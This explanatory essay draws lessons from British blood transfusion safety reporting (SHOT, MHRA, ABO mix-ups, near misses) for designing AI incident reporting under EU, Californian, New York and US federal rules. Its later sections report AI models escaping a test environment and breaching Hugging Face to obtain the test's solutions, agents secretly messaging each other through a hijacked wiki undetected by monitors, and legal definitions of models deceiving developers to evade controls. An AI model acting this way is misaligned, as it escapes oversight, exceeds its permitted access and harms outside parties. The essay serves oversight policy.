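# Lessons from Blood Transfusion Safety Reporting for Monitoring AI Incidents and Near Misses

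## Blood transfusion, its errors and how they are watched

A blood transfusion transfers blood, or part of it, from a donor to a patient. Blood services split most donations into components (red cells, platelets and plasma), and hospitals give each patient the component they lack. The four UK blood services issued about 2.16 million components in 2025, according to *SHOT Report* (2026), a summary by AABB, an association of blood banks. Haemovigilance is the monitoring of this process, from donor to patient, to find harms and errors and prevent them from recurring. In the United Kingdom this is mainly the job of Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT), an independent scheme that health professionals have run since 1996. Its thirty years of records make it a useful case for anyone who wants to set up a similar scheme for artificial intelligence (AI).

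### Blood groups and why a mismatch can kill

A person's ABO group depends on two markers on the surface of red cells, A and B. Group A cells carry A, group B cells carry B, AB cells carry both and O cells carry neither. From early childhood, people also make antibodies against any marker their own cells lack, according to *ABO Blood Groups*, a guide from the Northern Ireland blood service (NIBTS). A group O patient therefore has antibodies against both markers and can safely receive only O red cells, while an AB patient has neither antibody and can receive red cells of any ABO group. The rule is reversed for plasma, because plasma contains the donor's antibodies. Another marker, RhD, accounts for the "positive" or "negative" after the letter. People without it make antibodies to it only after a transfusion or a pregnancy, and those antibodies can harm a later baby.

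When red cells of the wrong ABO group enter a patient, the patient's antibodies bind to them and set off reactions that destroy the cells inside the blood vessels. Blood pressure may fall, clots may form throughout the circulation and the kidneys may fail. As little as 10 mL can cause symptoms, possibly within 15 minutes, according to *Acute haemolytic reactions* from Lifeblood, Australia's blood service. The New Zealand Blood Service's *Acute Haemolytic Transfusion Reaction* describes the reaction as usually worst when group A cells go into a group O patient.

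The outcome of a transfusion error is a poor guide to how bad the mistake was, because much depends on luck. The same bag given in error can leave one patient unharmed and kill another. Patient.info's *Blood transfusion reactions* estimates that a patient who gets someone else's red cells has about a one in three chance of an ABO mismatch, and that about one mismatch in ten is fatal. Together, these figures imply that roughly one such mix-up in thirty would kill. The scheme's first report, *SHOT Annual Report 1996/1997* (Williamson, Lowe and colleagues, 1998), described 15 ABO-incompatible transfusions. Six patients had no symptoms, three had minor reactions, five suffered serious harm and one died. The patient who died was group O, had received a whole unit of group A red cells, and needed intensive care and dialysis.

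### One unit of red cells, step by step

The blood service asks donors about their health, draws their blood, determines its group and tests it for infections such as HIV and hepatitis. A recently infected donor can still pass, because during a "window period" the blood is infectious but tests negative. Bacteria from the donor's skin can also get into the bag, which is mainly a problem with platelets, as de Jonge, Wiersum-Osselton and colleagues (2022) describe in *Haemovigilance*. Mistakes in identifying the donor's blood group were already extremely rare when SHOT began.

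SHOT's *Ten steps in transfusion* (2024) divides the hospital's part in transfusion into ten steps: the decision to transfuse, the request, the patient's sample, its receipt in the laboratory, testing, selection of a unit, labelling, collection, prescription and administration. Williamson and colleagues had full questionnaires on 63 transfusions of incorrect blood, which show what can go wrong during this process.

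An error in the request can mislead everyone who relies on it. In one case, somebody telephoned the laboratory and gave only the patient's name. The staff member who took the call made a wrong assumption, typed in the wrong date of birth and so identified the wrong patient.

Next a nurse or doctor takes a blood sample so that the laboratory can find the patient's blood group. If the tube is labelled with one patient's name but contains another's blood, the laboratory will match a unit to the wrong person, and later name checks won't catch the error. Transfusion staff call this "wrong blood in tube". In two of the 63 cases, staff swapped two patients' samples at the bedside. In one of these, they had used pre-labelled tubes, and the patient died.

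The laboratory then groups the sample, looks for other antibodies and tests whether a donor's cells are compatible with the patient's blood. *Wrong blood/wrong patient*, guidance from the UK transfusion committee JPAC, describes a safeguard in which the laboratory's computer can compare the new group with the patient's earlier results. This works only if the patient has an earlier result and staff can see it. In seven cases staff had issued blood without looking at existing records, and in another the night staff had no access to the computer that held them. Laboratory staff also got the group wrong 11 times, including three times when they had swapped samples and two when a splash had contaminated the test plate.

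Mistakes also occur in selection and labelling. One AB patient received group B plasma, which contains antibodies against A, because someone had reasoned wrongly about the blood groups. In another case, a correctly printed label was put on the wrong bag.

The unit now waits in a refrigerator until a porter, nurse or theatre worker collects it. NHS Lothian's *Blood Transfusion Process* (2023) requires the collector to bring a document with the patient's full identity. Collection was the weakest point in the chain in 1996–97. Staff skipped the formal identity check in 34 of the 63 cases, and in 19 of those they took the wrong unit. In the 22 cases where they made the check, they still took the wrong unit 6 times. All of these transfusions had gone wrong at some step, so the figures do not measure how often the check fails in ordinary use.

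In the final check, at the bedside, staff ask the patient's name and date of birth and compare the answers with the wristband and the bag. Staff omitted this check or did not complete it in 34 cases, usually with two people present, most often two qualified nurses. Eight patients had no wristband.

Even the right blood can harm a patient. In *Headline Data*, a chapter of SHOT's latest annual report, Narayan, Hughes and Poles (2026) counted 54 transfusion-related deaths for 2025. Circulatory overload, which may develop when a patient's heart cannot cope with the extra fluid, accounted for 24 of them, and blood that came too late accounted for another 15.

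Two thirds of the 63 early cases involved more than one error, and together the cases contained 142 failures or omissions. The weak points have stayed the same. Hospitals reported 44 ABO-incompatible red cell transfusions from 2015 to 2025, and Narayan and colleagues place the main error at collection in 17 of them and at administration in 20.

### From infected blood to national schemes

The first national schemes were set up in response to infections rather than mix-ups. In the 1970s and 1980s, blood and the medicines made from it spread HIV and hepatitis, and it took decades to establish how many people had been infected. The United Kingdom's Infected Blood Inquiry found in *The Report* (2024) that around 1,250 people with bleeding disorders had caught HIV from their treatment, and that three quarters of them had died. About 26,800 people caught hepatitis C from transfusions between 1970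 and 1991. The Inquiry attributes more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue. It also criticises the record-keeping, which made it impossible to trace each unit from donation to use. When universal screening of donations for hepatitis C began, no one searched for the people who had already received blood from infected donors, a process known as a look-back.

France reacted first in Europe. The first French AIDS cases appeared in mid-1981, and a press campaign turned contaminated blood into a national scandal in 1991, as *Success and Failure in Governance* (1999) recounts. The word "haemovigilance" was probably coined in France that same year, according to *Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) haemovigilance and progress is improving transfusion safety*. A law of January 1993 and a decree of January 1994 set up the French system. DGS/DH (1994), a circular from the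 French health ministry, explained the decree to those who had to apply it. Japan had started a scheme in 1992, if the chronology in *Haemovigilance in India during the COVID-19 pandemic* is right.

British specialists also suspected that hospitals' identification errors did as much harm as the blood itself, but they had few figures to check this. A working group of hospital and transfusion consultants formed in 1994, and SHOT opened in November 1996 as a voluntary, confidential scheme. The European Union's blood directive (2002/98/EC, 27 January 2003) legally required serious reactions and events to be reported. Nearly all member states have since set up schemes, according to the National Blood Authority's *Appendix I*, an Australian survey of other countries.

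De Jonge and colleagues point out that HIV and hepatitis transmission had already fallen significantly by the time the first haemovigilance schemes opened. The schemes could not have caused that early fall, and they soon expanded to cover harms other than infection.

### What SHOT receives

For SHOT's first report, 94 of the 424 hospitals that had received an information pack sent in 169 initial reports, and SHOT got back 141 completed questionnaires. Incorrect blood was by far the largest of the seven categories, with 81 of the 169 initial reports, and infections made up about 5%.

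SHOT analysed 4,046 reports for 2025, of which 3,358 (83.0%) were of errors. Narayan and colleagues class another 319, including circulatory overload, as possibly preventable and the remaining 369, mostly fevers and allergic reactions, as not preventable. About a third of all reports are near misses. The next largest group, 425 reports, concerns anti-D immunoglobulin, an injection that stops RhD-negative women from forming antibodies in pregnancy. Another 359 reports concern incorrect components, 323 concern handling and storage errors, and 308 concern delays. There were no confirmed or probable infections from transfusions.

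An increase in reports need not mean that transfusion has become more dangerous. Heavier use of blood cannot explain the growth, because the UK blood services issued 2.43 million units of red cells alone in SHOT's first year, more than all components combined in 2025. Much of the growth must come from wider participation and a longer list of things to report. Dr Megan Rowley, who chairs SHOT's steering group, describes in the *Foreword* how the scheme added categories over the years, including near misses.

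The 83.0% is the share of errors among the reports SHOT accepts, so it does not mean that 83% of the harm from transfusion comes from mistakes. The current definitions in SHOT (2026) exclude mild fevers and rashes after a transfusion but include many errors that harmed nobody. A scheme with other rules would produce a different figure.

### Reactions, events and imputability

A reaction occurs in a person's body. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, defines a serious adverse reaction as an unintended response in a patient, associated with a transfusion, that is fatal, life-threatening or disabling, or that causes or prolongs illness or a hospital stay. An adverse event is an error or failure in the process, whether or not it did harm. The MHRA calls an event serious if it might lead to harm of that severity.

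Reactions and events can occur separately. A patient can have a severe allergic reaction to correctly matched blood even though nobody made an error. If a patient receives blood meant for someone else, that is an event, but the patient may feel nothing if the blood group is compatible. A near miss is an error that could have led to a wrong transfusion or a reaction but was discovered before the transfusion started. SHOT also has a category called "right blood right patient", for transfusions that reached the intended person despite a serious error in identification or prescription. Other bodies use different definitions, and de Jonge and colleagues report that the EU, the World Health Organization and the drug-safety system do not agree on what "adverse event" means.

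Imputability is a graded judgment of how likely it is that the transfusion caused the harm. Patients who need blood are often very ill, and one who becomes breathless an hour later may have reacted to the blood or may have a failing heart. SHOT grades such cases from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Excluded or unlikely | Clearly or conclusively favours another cause |
| 1 | Possible | Indeterminate, or other causes may exist |
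| 2 | Likely or probable | Clearly favours the transfusion as the cause |
| 3 | Certain | Conclusive beyond reasonable doubt |

There is also a "not assessable" label for cases with too little information. Of the 54 deaths in 2025, SHOT graded one as certain and the other 53 as likely or possible. The grades let a scheme keep doubtful cases on file, where a pattern may show up later, without claiming that blood killed each patient. They also mean that a total such as 54 deaths depends partly on where the scheme sets its threshold.

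### Waiting for reports and looking for cases

Like most schemes, SHOT relies on passive surveillance, which means that hospital staff have to notice that something has gone wrong and report it. Of the 63 incorrect transfusions among the early cases, only six came to light because the patient reacted. Laboratory staff discovered 28 and ward staff 25, sometimes by accident. In one hospital, laboratory workers went to replace the emergency O-negative units and found them still in place, because someone had taken another patient's O-negative blood by mistake. In another, nurses rang to ask when their platelets would be ready, and the blood bank traced them to a different ward.

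The figures leave out errors that nobody discovers. They also leave out many reactions, because the symptoms are often vague or late and the patients were already unwell. Even when staff recognise a case, the report takes time to arrive. In the first year, half of the initial reports took at least 30 days to reach SHOT, and half of the detailed questionnaires took at least another 49 days.

In active surveillance, someone follows up transfusions whatever their outcome, or searches patients' records for signs of a reaction. De Jonge and colleagues consider it well established that this raises reporting rates. They cite a large study in specialist hospitals where researchers who searched for heart and lung reactions found a different number from the one staff had reported. Active surveillance is labour-intensive. Software could screen electronic records for likely reactions, but few hospitals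 had adopted it by 2022. A passive count is therefore best read as a minimum, and a rise in it may only mean that staff have become better at noticing reactions.

### AI models, agents and incidents

A deployed AI model is a trained program that people are using for real work, such as a chatbot on a website or a system that drafts a doctor's letters. It takes in text, images or other data and returns an output, and in the simplest case a person decides what to do with that output. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by browsing the web, running code or sending messages, often over many steps without a person approving each one. In ordinary use, an "AI incident" is any occasion when such a system did harm or went visibly wrong, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or an agent deleting files it should not have touched. The phrase is looser than any used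 in transfusion, because it covers harms, errors and near misses alike and leaves open how far the AI caused the result. Hospitals and blood services have spent thirty years learning to separate those things, collect reports of them and act on what they found. The question is which parts of their system would work for AI.

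## Who must report, what, and to whom

British hospitals report transfusion problems to two bodies, the MHRA and SHOT. Under the Blood Safety and Quality Regulations 2005, which put the EU's blood directive into British law, blood services and hospital blood banks must notify the MHRA of serious adverse reactions and serious adverse events. The MHRA inspects these organisations and can order them to change how they work. SHOT has no such power. It collects reports on many of the same cases and a wide range of others, asks for far more detail about each, and publishes its experts' analysis. Hospitals start both kinds of report on the same MHRA website, called SABRE.

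The legal duty to report events covers the donation, testing, processing, storage and distribution of blood. A nurse's mistake at the bedside usually falls outside this duty and is reported only to SHOT. This exclusion matters because the bedside is one of the two places where most ABO mix-ups happen. Potential harm is enough to make an event serious, so a laboratory that catches a dangerous mistake in time may still have to report it.

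This split lets the MHRA check that a laboratory has fixed what went wrong, while SHOT's specialists can ask a ward how two nurses came to skip a check without having to decide whether anyone broke a rule. It also means extra paperwork, two sets of definitions and two national totals that do not match. SHOT depends on hospitals' goodwill. Most sent it nothing in its first year, and it still cannot make them follow its recommendations. Calling the scheme voluntary is now slightly misleading, though, because professional standards expect hospitals to take part.

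### The French and American designs

In France, every hospital and blood centre must appoint a haemovigilance officer, and doctors and nurses must tell that officer about any unexpected reaction to a transfusion, however mild. Regional coordinators support the officers and review their reports, and a national agency, now the medicines regulator ANSM, runs the network. A nurse whose patient starts shivering knows whom to call, and the officer knows the hospital well enough to find out what happened. Reports of mild cases are also useful because a busy hospital that reports none in a year is probably not looking for them. But the network takes a lot of staff time, and its reports go to a state agency that must both learn from hospitals and regulate blood products.

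The United States combines a narrow legal duty to report with a voluntary programme. When a transfusion or donation kills someone, the responsible facility must notify the Food and Drug Administration as soon as possible and send a written report within seven days. Under a separate rule, facilities have 45 days to report manufacturing errors that may have affected blood already sent out. Hospitals can report non-fatal reactions to a surveillance programme that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention opened to them in 2010. Participating hospitals use standard definitions and submit the number of units they transfused, so they can compare themselves with one another. The programme's weakness is that hospitals choose whether to join, so those that do may differ from the rest.

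A duty to report only deaths is easy to understand and enforce, but an authority that relied on it would miss most of what the SHOT scheme learns from. SHOT counted about one death for every 75 reports in 2025.

In all three countries, reports on patients usually come from hospitals, which did not produce the blood, while AI laws place the duty to report mainly on the company that built the model.

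### Europe's two duties

China's generative AI regulation of August 2023 was an early AI rule to include reporting. It requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). These requirements mostly concern what a model writes. The European Union's AI Act is closer to haemovigilance and contains two separate reporting duties.

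Article 73 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

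The European Commission's *Article 73* sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. This test is a simpler version of the imputability grades used in transfusion reporting. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

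It is unclear when this duty starts, but on the most natural reading, Article 73 is already in force and has almost nothing to apply to until the end of 2027. The law firm Cobalt reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed parts of the Act. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the legal text, gives the amended timetable. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. These do not include the chapter containing Article 73, but they do include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

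The other duty, already in force, falls on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

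A voluntary Code of Practice specifies "undue delay" in days. Providers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines and the later requirements, which are an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related patterns the provider has noticed, which can include data on near misses. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

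### State laws and federal advice in the United States

Reuters journalists Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law generally requires American AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Older laws cover some of the consequences. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states have laws on leaks of personal data. But a company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaks and nobody is harmed.

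California went furthest towards filling this gap. Its SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform a suitable authority. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the four kinds of incident that qualify:

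- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

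The last kind doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The governor's office announced a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the duties start on 1 January 2027. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the Act also sets up a state office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Illinois has adopted a similar framework. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the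 FRONTIER Act, which would bring incident reporting to the federal level. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks on how fast the bill appeared.

In October 2026 three federal agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The definition applies whether the agent was in development, under evaluation or in use, and whether or not anybody outside the company noticed. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat the action as instructed and look for the cause elsewhere.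 The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

### Which rules reach near misses

The federal practices go furthest here. They define a near miss as an occurrence that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, though somebody still has to notice it. The binding rules require much less:

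| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of systemic-risk models to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk |
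| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | As in California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developers and evaluators of agents to government, affected parties and the public | Voluntary | Yes |

California's deception clause is the only part of these laws that makes a harmless event reportable in itself, and it is narrow. If an agent tries to delete a customer's database but fails because it lacks permission, it has deceived nobody, and the company could reasonably conclude that catastrophic risk has not increased. A British blood bank would have to report an equally dangerous mistake even if it caught the mistake in time.

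### What the public databases collect

Some public databases of AI incidents accept near misses. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC, a British-based collection, includes potentially harmful events that have become public. Both accept submissions from anyone. A third database, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), scans the news media and counts an event as an incident only if harm resulted.

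A hospital that reports to SHOT can check the blood sample, the staff rota and the laboratory's computer records, while a volunteer who submits a newspaper article to an AI incident database has only the article. These databases also miss incidents that the press does not cover. Wei and Heim consider them a good first step, but find that they lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

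A database may record the same incident more than once. The OECD's monitor has at least three overlapping entries on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, all with AI-generated summaries that the OECD warns do not represent its official views. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records a breach in which no customer data was stolen. A week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms and the removal of data. The third, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), added models from Meta and Anthropic and an investigation by the state of Alabama. Someone who counted these entries would get three incidents, and someone who read only one of the first two would get a different idea of the damage depending on which it was.

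### One break-in under every rule

The event behind those entries is the best test so far of the reporting rules. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, the models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's solutions. OpenAI disclosed the event itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

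*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California's officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's wording. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models for a while, but the clauses on loss of control and stolen weights both require death or bodily injury. A break-in at one company also fell far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The remaining clause, on deception, requires both that the developer was deceived and that catastrophic risk materially increased. New York's law uses the same definition, so it would probably have led to the same result.

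OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but the next one may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the rules. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 binds providers of models already on the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

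Küsters has the stronger case on that model alone, but if another of the models involved was already on sale, the duty could apply to that one. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, whose commitments, according to act legal, cover a model's whole life, including the period before release. OpenAI may therefore have owed the AI Office a report under the Code, even if the statute didn't require one. Article 73 did not apply because it concerns high-risk systems, and none of the rules for those systems had started to apply.

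The event clearly meets the federal agencies' definition of a control incident, because the models took significant actions that nobody had instructed, got past the operator's controls and affected an outside company. But the agencies published that definition three months after the event, and following it is optional.

The European regulator got a notification that may have been voluntary, and California's law required none. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research institute GovAI, also criticizes the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a report or routine sharing of lessons among developers. The brief says OpenAI's voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

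Blood rules have no comparable gap. They cover testing and processing inside the blood service, before a unit reaches a hospital, because a mistake made there can carry through to patients. People assumed that an AI model under test could not harm outsiders because, like an untested blood donation, it had not been released. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased model can harm them.

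OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, and on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover a repeat of what happened in July but miss many other incidents. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI without waiting for an amendment, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena can extract facts about events that people already know of, but it does not help with undisclosed ones.

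A second case shows how much reporting depends on the company noticing an incident. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months in spring 2026 and used it to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. None of the monitoring in place had picked up the agents' activity, as if only a visitor had spotted a mix-up in a hospital. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applies.

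### Proposals for a better system

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations to address these gaps. Mandatory reporting should include near misses and cover models in training, in evaluation and in use inside the company. Sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, should get an independent investigation. To provide better evidence, the brief recommends making agents easier to identify and specifying in law which data developers must keep. It also recommends trialling legal safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers should be required to plan how they will fix a failure, and someone should check that they fixed it and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

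British practice partly supports the first recommendation. The MHRA's rules show that a law can require reports of errors that hurt nobody, as long as it limits them to errors that might have caused serious harm. British law leaves the many smaller and messier near misses to SHOT, and GovAI's brief would need a similar cut-off to avoid overwhelming regulators. The Hugging Face case would have been reportable under the second recommendation only if the law's definition of harm also changed, because California's existing clauses would still have required an injury or a catastrophe.

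An older proposal puts more weight on who does the reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a scheme in which companies would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and organisations could voluntarily report other incidents under clear guidelines, and members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a simple channel of their own. Shared definitions would make the reports comparable, and an independent agency would investigate the most serious cases, much as transport accident boards do.

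CSET chose this mixture because each channel fails in a different way. It is especially wary of voluntary reporting, which it found had led to missing incidents and data that could not be compared in American healthcare. SHOT is a partial counterexample, since it began as a voluntary scheme and produced thirty years of usable records. But it had one national set of forms, specialist staff to query the answers and, from 2005, a legal duty alongside it. The German wiki is a good argument for CSET's third channel, because the people who found it had no formal role in any reporting system.

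Wei and Heim offer a way to compare designs. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

1. its goal (learning from incidents or holding someone accountable);
2. who submits reports and who receives them;
3. whether it deals with safety, rights or security;
4. how far a danger must have developed before it counts;
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
6. who gets to know the reporter's identity;
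7. what the receiver does next.

They then looked at how American regulators and industries made these choices in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine fields had something more than an independent database.

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that systems which pursue both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim propose building several systems with one goal each, and the division between the MHRA and SHOT is a working example. The systems set up for AI so far mainly serve accountability. The AI Office can fine companies, and California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody in AI does SHOT's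 job of collecting detailed accounts of failures from across the industry and publishing the lessons, without the power to punish anyone.

The closest equivalent in AI is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats to their models and worrying new capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, reported that details of how members use the agreement were unclear. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) has since called for "timely notification of actionable information" to the right people. A private exchange among the largest developers may well prevent some incidents from recurring, but it does not include the hospitals, customers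 and smaller firms that run the models.

Matias and Zhang, who study the effects of technology on society, think all of this focuses too much on the largest developers. New York's law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, but an agent's risk depends more on how independently it acts, where it runs and what tools it has. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, often cannot see what happens to the models after release. Matias and Zhang therefore want organisations along the whole supply chain to report. France similarly required an officer in each hospital as well as in each blood centre.

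### Burden, secrecy and overlap

Companies object that they already report to too many authorities. A bank in the EU whose AI system fails might have to consider the AI Act, the financial sector's rules on computer failures (DORA), the general cybersecurity rules (NIS2) and data protection law. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law has an equivalent reporting duty or the system is a medical device. The consultancy RSM calls this "only partial relief", because companies not covered by these exceptions must still report twice. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises clients to align their procedures for the different regimes early on.

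Some overlap between reporting systems is useful. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation authority's systems, which included at least ten besides the main one. The authority's own air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that somebody else had already reported. Duplicates did little damage there because somebody matched them up. Without matching, one event can end up with several entries, as a single break-in did in the OECD's records. Starting both reports on one website, as Britain does, could save work for the people who fill in the forms.

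The burden on those who receive reports may be harder to reduce. When the EU's new enforcement powers took effect, the unit in charge of them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. A sudden surge in near-miss reports would leave them little time for other work. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside the companies, where automatic monitors produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them. California has not yet decided how it will sort incoming information about incidents. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and coauthors count that decision among those that will shape the law's effect for years. SHOT kept its workload manageable by writing strict definitions and excluding mild reactions.

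IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* observed that developers hesitate to disclose information that might expose them to lawsuits. A detailed account of a break-in could also help the next attacker. SB 53 responds by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, but outsiders worry that the reports will then stay inside government. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so another developer may learn that an incident happened without learning how to prevent it.

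SHOT's publications take a middle course by leaving out the names of hospitals and patients but describing individual cases in enough detail for a transfusion nurse at another hospital to recognise the same weakness on her own ward. Anonymity is easier to preserve among hundreds of hospitals than among a handful of AI developers, where a description of the model and the test might immediately identify the company.

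## How near misses are caught and what they show

An error becomes a near miss only if somebody notices it in time. Otherwise it turns into an accident or leaves no trace. A count of near misses therefore reflects how good people are at finding errors as well as how often they make them. For example, "wrong blood in tube" errors are hard to notice because a mislabelled tube looks exactly like a correct one.

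### How a mislabelled tube comes to light

In *Moments that matter*, Rosa and Narayan describe a patient in an emergency department who needed red cells. A doctor relied on the wrong bed-space number and drew blood from a different patient without asking for a name. The doctor filled two tubes from the same needle, one for the blood group test and one to confirm it. The doctor then walked away from the bed, labelled the first tube with the intended patient's details and asked a nurse to label the second.

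Nothing on the tubes showed whose blood they contained. The laboratory discovered the mistake because it had tested the intended patient before. The earlier result was group O, RhD-negative, and the new samples were AB, RhD-positive. Transfusing AB red cells into a group O patient could have been fatal.

If a patient is new to the hospital, the laboratory has no earlier result to compare. Since 2012, British practice has required laboratories to test a patient's blood group on two separate occasions before issuing red cells of that group. Until then, the patient can receive group O cells. A second sample catches a swap if someone identifies the patient again before taking it. In this case both tubes came from one needle, so without the earlier record the laboratory would have had two matching results for the wrong person. Rosa and Narayan advise taking the two samples at different times,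 preferably with different staff taking each one.

Sometimes the record on file is the wrong one. *Error Reports with No Harm*, Hughes and Poles's chapters for SHOT on near misses in 2025, reports 58 cases in which the mistake was in an older sample. A later confirmatory sample often exposed it. One of the errors reported that year dated from 2009. When two results disagree, the laboratory knows that one belongs to somebody else, but it needs further evidence to tell which.

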